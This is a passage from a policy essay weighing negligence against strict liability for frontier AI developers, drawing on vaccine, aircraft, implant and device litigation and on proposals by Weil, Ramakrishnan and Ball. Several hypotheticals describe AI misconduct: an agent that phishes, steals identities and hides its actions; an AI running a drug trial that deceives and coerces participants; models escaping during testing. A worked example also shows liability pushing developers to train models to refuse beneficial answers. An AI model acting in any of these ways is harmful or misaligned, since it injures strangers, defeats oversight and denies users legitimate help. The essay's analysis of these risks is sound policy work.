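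Negligence works better in the model. The company escapes liability once its car meets a set standard, so it invests heavily to meet it sooner. A stricter standard still delays the launch, and it improves long-run safety only if it exceeds the level the company would eventually have reached anyway.

These results favor negligence, but they depend on conditions that frontier AI may not meet. The court in the model can see exactly how safe the car is, which removes one of the main reasons for strict liability. Buyers also know how safe it is and bear some of the harm, so they won't pay much for a dangerous car even when its maker isn't liable. Strangers harmed by an AI agent have no such influence over its maker. Dawid and Muehlheusser chose the cost of investment so that a threshold would exist, so the 29% threshold is not a finding about real companies. The company in the model also has no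 competitors, so the model shows how liability affects a launch date but not who wins a race.

Baumann and Heine model a race in which several companies compete to bring out a new product, and the first to succeed gets the whole market. Each company chooses how fast to work, but working faster costs more and leaves less time to find dangerous flaws. With more competitors, every company works faster and the winning product is more likely to cause harm. In the version published in 2013, they conclude that competition leads companies to launch too early, and that courts may need to award damages greater than the actual harm to slow them down.

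In the early 1980s, Xerox developed a copier on a shortened schedule because of Japanese competition. The company discovered a wiring fault only when the copier was already in trial production, and had to replace manufacturing equipment at a cost of more than $1 million.

Their model also casts doubt on the idea that a rival will speed up when the leader slows down. In it, each company works faster when the others do, because it fears losing, and eases off when they slow. Suppose two developers would each need a year on average to reach a goal if working alone. If liability slows one of them by 10% and the other responds by slowing 3%, the first developer's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 48%, and the average time until someone wins rises from 6 months to 6.4.

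The liable developer still loses some ground. Baumann and Heine also assume that every company faces the same liability rule and wants only profit. But a government with military reasons for wanting its companies to lead might respond to a rival's delay by spending more.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines competition further along the supply chain, among businesses such as travel agencies that all use one company's language model to serve customers. Each business loses money when its chatbot gives harmful answers, so a safer chatbot gives it an edge over the others. Competition therefore leads these businesses to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits.

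The company that provides the model may spend too little on safety, because its safety work helps every business that uses the model but it can't collect the full value of that work in fees. Tsoy finds that larger fines for accidents or a minimum safety standard would increase spending on safety, but would also lower profits and might slow the adoption of AI. A very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies would raise both safety and profits, but taxpayers would pay for them.

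Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes a single provider, so there is no foreign developer who could take that provider's place. None of the three models covers the situation the race argument is about, in which the liability rule doesn't apply to a rival.

### Weighing the lead against safety

Even if liability helps a rival, the gain in safety may be larger than the rival's benefit. Suppose strict liability lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.7%, which prevents $300 million of expected harm a year, but raises the chance of losing the lead that year by one percentage point. The rule is then worthwhile only if losing the lead would cost less than $30 billion.

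These numbers are invented, and no study provides real ones. People who expect the leading country to gain lasting military or political control will put the cost of losing far above $30 billion, while those who expect several countries to have similar systems within months will put it much lower. The gain in safety is just as uncertain. It would be larger if the race is already pushing developers to release models too early, as Baumann and Heine's model predicts. A country could also lose its lead after a serious accident, for example if its government halted training while it investigated.

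If a national lead has great value, most of that value goes to the country rather than the developer, so it is a spillover benefit. For such benefits, Shavell proposes a subsidy alongside liability. A government could provide one by funding computing power or safety research, which would offset the developer's extra costs without removing its reason to be careful. Exempting developers from liability would also lower their costs, but it would give the largest savings to those whose models do the most harm.

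## What carries over to frontier AI and what does not

No older industry closely resembles frontier AI, but comparing the cases helps explain when liability held back useful products and when it prevented harm. The table lists them alongside frontier AI. Few of the studies reported profit margins, so that column has gaps.

| Case | Who was harmed | Who controlled the risk | Regulator's approval | Profit margin | Ability to pay | Effect on innovation | Effect on safety |
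|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccines | Vaccinated children | Maker | Yes | Modest | Doubtful in the worst case | After most suits ended, more trials in one study and no clear change in another | Unknown |
| Small aircraft | Mostly pilots and passengers | Pilot, owner and maker | Yes | Not reported | Mixed | Production recovered after 1994, cause uncertain | About 14% fewer accidents once pilots could not sue; effect on design unknown |
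| Prescription drugs | Patients | Maker and doctor | Yes | Higher than for vaccines | Usually good | Some useful products withdrawn; effect on research unknown | Unknown |
| Implant materials | Patients | Implant maker, not supplier | Yes, for the implant | Supplier earned about five cents per jaw implant | Supplier good, implant maker bankrupt | Implant patents 14% to 36% below expectation | Unknown |
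| Medical devices | Patients | Maker | Usually a check against older devices | Not reported | Good | Applications about 40% less likely during mass suits; patents steady | More safety patents; injury data unreliable |
| Toxic waste | Neighbors and workers | Plant owner | No product approval | Not reported | Poor for small firms | Not measured | Possibly fewer injuries |
| Texas oil wells | Neighbors and the state | Driller | Yearly license | Not reported | Poor before bonds | Not measured | 65% fewer abandoned wells after bonds |
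| Nuclear power | Neighbors | Reactor owner | Yes | Not reported | About $16.3 billion, pooled | Not measured | Not measured |
| Frontier AI | Users and strangers | Developer, business customer and user | Not required by American law | Not reported | Good for ordinary claims, poor for catastrophes | No reliable estimate | No reliable estimate |

### When liability did the most damage

Liability was most likely to drive useful products off the market when it cost a company far more than it earned from them. DuPont's legal bills were thousands of times its revenue from jaw implants, and Bendectin's legal and insurance costs nearly equaled its sales. Across the drug industry, suits cost only about 2% of sales, and Garber found hardly any plausible cases after 1990 in which liability reduced a drug's supply.

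The damage was also greater when the company paying could do little to reduce the danger. DuPont did not design the jaw implant, and Cessna could not redesign planes it had sold decades earlier. Device makers, who did control their designs, delayed new products during mass lawsuits but also filed more safety patents.

Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes a similar test for stricter liability. He asks what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. AI financial advisers fail his test because they can't control the market and a crash hits all their customers at once.

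### Can AI developers pay?

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and has revenue of $50 billion a year. Ordinary claims of $1 billion a year would cost it 2% of revenue, about the same share as for drug companies. If it also has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, that adds $10 billion a year in expected harm, or 20% of revenue. But the developer could pay only half of that loss, so its own expected cost from a catastrophe is $5 billion a year. That might slow the company down without making it as careful as it should be.

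The leading developers differ in wealth. Google and Meta earn large profits from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on investors. Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a Bloomberg report that large American technology companies would spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026. None of that money is set aside for victims, and much of it buys chips and data centers, which might fetch little after an AI catastrophe. The developer's shares could also collapse just as victims file claims.

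A rich company could also shield its assets by putting its most dangerous work in a subsidiary, as *Bestfoods* allows. Most innovation studies concern losses that the companies could pay, so they are a poor guide to how liability alone would affect the risk of an AI catastrophe.

### No required safety approval

No American law requires an agency to approve a frontier model's safety before release, although California and New York require developers to disclose their precautions against catastrophic misuse. Philipson and colleagues' argument that liability adds little depends on there being a strict regulator. Without one, liability can improve safety more, so the vaccine and device studies probably understate its benefits for AI.

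Studies of drugs and medical devices may also understate how much liability would slow AI innovation. A drug company can point to FDA approval in court, and the makers of the riskiest medical devices are immune from most suits over design. An AI developer has no comparable defense, so its liability is harder to predict.

Ramakrishnan adds that regulators of cars, chemicals and consumer products can punish companies that hide dangers. If lawsuits are the main threat, a developer may prefer not to look for dangers, because its test results could become evidence against it.

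### Victims who are not customers

In most of the research on innovation, the victims were patients or customers. Customers can press a company for safer products, as hospitals did with CT scanners. Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that strangers harmed by an AI system have no such influence.

Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The user could not reasonably have foreseen this, and the victims may be unable to prove that a particular precaution by the developer would have prevented it. A Rhode Island bill that he helped design would make the developer liable for the harm if a human who did the same thing would be liable, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the harm or could have foreseen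 it.

Studies of medical products, which mainly harm the patients who use them, understate the case for liability when AI harms strangers. Studies of toxic waste and oil drilling are better guides. User moral hazard, the risk that people take less care when they expect compensation, also matters less, because a victim of identity theft has much less control over the danger than a pilot has over a plane.

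### Risks without an accident record

Insurers rely on past claims to set premiums. Ball (2025) notes in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* that new products are harder to insure because they have no claims history. Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. In this respect, evidence from industries with long accident records probably understates how much liability would discourage AI developers.

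Weil sees an advantage in liability because experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to judge the danger in advance, whereas a liable company pays according to the harm that occurs. But deterrence has to work before an accident, so it depends on what managers expect, and a company that thinks a catastrophe is impossible won't spend money to prevent one.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities. A developer that could neither find affordable insurance nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself could not release the model. Insurers would then act much like a licensing agency, with little data to guide them.

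### Harm that is hard to trace

Bendectin's maker paid to defend a drug that no sound study had linked to birth defects, but AI developers may more often escape paying for harm that their models did cause. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that when a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. If victims can trace only one such theft in five, the developer faces about a fifth of the liability it should. The threat of lawsuits would then discourage innovation less, and prevent less harm, than in industries where the source of an injury is obvious.

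Chatbots also raise the Bendectin problem. Among hundreds of millions of users, thousands would die by suicide each year even if chatbots played no part, and courts will have to determine in which cases a chatbot contributed.

How a developer releases a model affects how easily victims can trace harm to it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can log what users do, but it usually can't see how people use a downloaded copy. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer could therefore reduce its liability by choosing the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, a court could treat that choice as careless, but strict liability lacks this deterrent because the developer's reasons for the choice don't matter.

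### Models that last months, not decades

Aircraft makers paid liability claims on planes they had sold decades earlier. AI developers replace their models much faster and can repair or withdraw the ones they host, so claims over old products should be a smaller burden for them. The aircraft case is a better guide to downloadable models, which the developer cannot recall.

The device studies may also overstate how long lawsuits would delay AI products. An AI company that held back new versions for the seven years that mass litigation typically takes would lose its market. Character.AI and OpenAI announced new safeguards while families were still suing them. But by the time a verdict arrives years later, the developer will have replaced the model it concerns, and may learn little from it about how to make the current one safer.

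### One model inside thousands of products

A frontier model, like DuPont's Teflon, is an input that other businesses build into their own products. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases, causing a patient to get the wrong diagnosis. If the original developer had to pay, it might stop supplying universities. Courts protect the makers of sound components, as they protected DuPont, partly because these companies could not insure against every possible use.

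Unlike DuPont, an AI developer usually knows more about its product than its customers do. It can test the model, monitor the uses it hosts and block a dangerous customer without cutting off a whole industry. The implant case is therefore a good guide to liability for everything customers do with a model, but it overstates the likely damage from liability for faults in the model itself.

AI developers also can't leave the business as cheaply as DuPont left implants, because their business depends on the models. They can still avoid the riskiest customers. Ramakrishnan suggests that strict liability might push a developer from consumer chatbots, which some mentally ill people use, toward equally profitable business services. A fault in a widely used model could also affect thousands of products at once, and insurers find such simultaneous losses especially hard to cover.

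### Benefits that developers cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan objects mainly that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, even though they collect only part of the benefit. This applies to individual answers as well as whole products. Suppose an answer about safe doses of a common medicine is worth 10 cents to the average user and earns the developer 1 cent. A few users will misuse it, so each answer also causes 3 cents of expected harm.

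Society gains 7 cents from the answer, but a strictly liable developer loses 2 cents and has a reason to train the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer can let the model answer if the developer expects a court to consider the answer reasonable.

Weil, like Shavell, would keep strict liability and subsidize the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general grant would not help, because the developer keeps the money whether or not its model answers. Only a payment of more than 2 cents per answer would change the developer's decision, and no government could run such a scheme for every useful thing a model does.

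This is a good objection to strict liability for everything a chatbot says. It is much weaker against a law limited to catastrophes, which would not cover ordinary medical answers. Weil also argues that developers can often reduce risks without giving up much of the benefit, in which case liability mainly pushes them to do so.

Vaccines are the closest historical parallel. Lawsuits made these very valuable products much more expensive, but raising demand for them did more for research than protecting manufacturers from liability did. This suggests that rewarding a product's benefits can encourage research more than removing liability does. Neither Weil nor Ramakrishnan estimates the size of AI's spillover benefits.

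### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI with blasting and with keeping a pet tiger. Like Shavell, he thinks negligence is too narrow, because courts examine how carefully someone did a risky thing but not whether it was worth doing. He expects courts to ask only whether an AI developer followed standard safety practices, even though nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to look for better methods.

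Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find it careless to release a product at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it argued in its defense that it could not have prevented its model's dangerous behavior.

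The law may well allow such claims, but winning them can take decades, as it did for the families who sued over the Beech V-tail. Under the broader rule Weil wants, those families would have had to prove only that the tail caused the crash, not that it was defective.

Weil's most distinctive proposal is to address catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate by having courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That is $2 billion of expected harm, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

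The $2 billion award covers the full risk only if every deployment this dangerous leads to a successful suit. If only one in ten does, each award would have to be $20 billion. Weil recognizes that near misses must be common for the method to work. If there were 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, awards could cover a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the most a company could insure, but with ten near misses they could cover one only ten times larger.

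American law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts resist awards many times larger than the actual harm, while this one would be 200 times larger. The award would depend on a jury's estimate of a tiny probability, so a jury that chose 0.4% instead of 0.2% would double it. Garber concluded that vague standards for punitive damages did harm in the drug industry, and a formula based on such a guess could be even vaguer.

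Weil argues that liability will slow AI only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when society should want caution. The implant suppliers are a counterexample, because they earned almost none of the value their materials had for patients. Weil's argument is more convincing for a developer that earns a large share of the value it creates.

### Ramakrishnan's case for better negligence law

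Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but close two gaps in it. Negligence law often provides no remedy for purely financial or emotional harm, so someone defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent might have no claim. He would require developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from doing things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them.

He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to kill himself. The family would then not need an expert to explain what the developer did wrong, which matters because many independent experts used to work for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models. In a stronger version of the rule, the developer would have to prove it had been careful.

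With these changes, negligence would give victims of obvious malfunctions much of what Weil wants. It would also cover models that escape during testing, which product liability might not. Weil and Ramakrishnan still disagree about misuse. If a student learns enough programming from a model to steal cryptocurrency, Ramakrishnan thinks the developer should not have to pay simply because its model made the theft possible.

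He also argues that negligence works better when a company cannot pay for a catastrophe. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of damage and chooses among three safety programs. The table extends the example by calculating the developer's expected cost under each rule, in millions of dollars.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Strict liability | Negligence, court requires "advanced" | Negligence, court requires "comprehensive" |
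|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | **60** | 60 | **60** |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | **50** | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 200 |

The lowest cost in each column is in bold. The developer chooses the basic program under strict liability and the advanced one under negligence, but it chooses the advanced one only if the court requires nothing more. The comprehensive program is best for society because it costs $200 million and prevents far more than that in expected harm. But if a court required it, the developer would choose the basic program and risk bankruptcy rather than pay for the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programs, but his numbers support this only for the advanced one.

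In theory, compulsory insurance would solve the problem, just as bonds helped solve it for Texas drillers. But $200 billion of cover is 12 times what the entire Price-Anderson system could pay.

Ramakrishnan accepts that neither rule is enough. He also worries that a developer already facing ruinous claims might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to pay them. He would require developers by law to investigate and reduce the risks they create, and would give independent experts or officials the power to check their work. Legislators could also impose extra damages when a developer harms someone after failing to look for the danger or to hire outside auditors.

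His concern about evidence has some support from the aircraft industry, where fear of lawsuits led at least one manufacturer to remove useful safety advice from its manuals. Extra damages for failing to investigate would reduce the incentive to stay ignorant.

### Ball's doubts about courts

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, calls the twentieth-century expansion of American liability a failure. His leading example is the weedkiller Roundup. A San Francisco jury awarded $289 million to a school groundskeeper with cancer, although the Environmental Protection Agency considered the product unlikely to cause cancer. The award fell to $21 million after appeals, but Roundup's makers have since paid more than $10 billion over similar claims. The science was less one-sided than Ball suggests, because the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified the active ingredient as probably carcinogenic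 in 2015.

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* raises the related concern that judges without technical knowledge could steer AI development in unintended directions. Weil replies that strict liability is easier for a court to apply than negligence, because the court need not decide what reasonable care would have been. That is true, but the court must still decide what caused the harm, which was the main difficulty with Bendectin. The punitive damages Weil proposes would require even more technical judgment than an ordinary negligence case.

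Ball's second doubt is whether liability changes what companies do. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), he writes that it only weakly encourages them to prevent extreme risks, because managers tend to put such risks out of their minds. He refers to empirical evidence but names no studies. For smaller harms, the evidence shows that liability does change behavior. Texas drillers abandoned fewer wells when they had to post bonds, and factories polluted more when their parent companies gained protection from liability. But neither case involved a catastrophe, and in nuclear power nobody has separated the effect of liability from that of regulation, so his narrower claim about extreme risks could still be right.

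One of Ball's alternatives is to let developers and their business customers divide the risk by contract. AI systems could negotiate the terms, and a developer might offer more protection to a florist than to a hospital. Ball thinks the contracts could also provide compensation for third parties. But third parties wouldn't take part in the negotiation, so the law would still have to determine what they were owed.

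*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes certification instead. Government-licensed private bodies would set safety standards, and developers that chose to join would gain protection from suits over customers' misuse of their models. According to a summary, *Liability for Misuse of Models*, these bodies would audit developers once a year. A developer would lose its protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

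*Riegel* is the best available test of this bargain. Protection from design suits seems to have brought more new devices, but nobody knows whether they were as safe. FDA approval also requires clinical evidence for each of these devices, probably a more demanding check than a yearly audit. The V-tail, which the aviation regulator left alone for decades, shows what can happen when the body that sets the standard is too lenient. Ball's plan would still allow suits over recklessness, but a family would need evidence of what the developer knew before it could sue.
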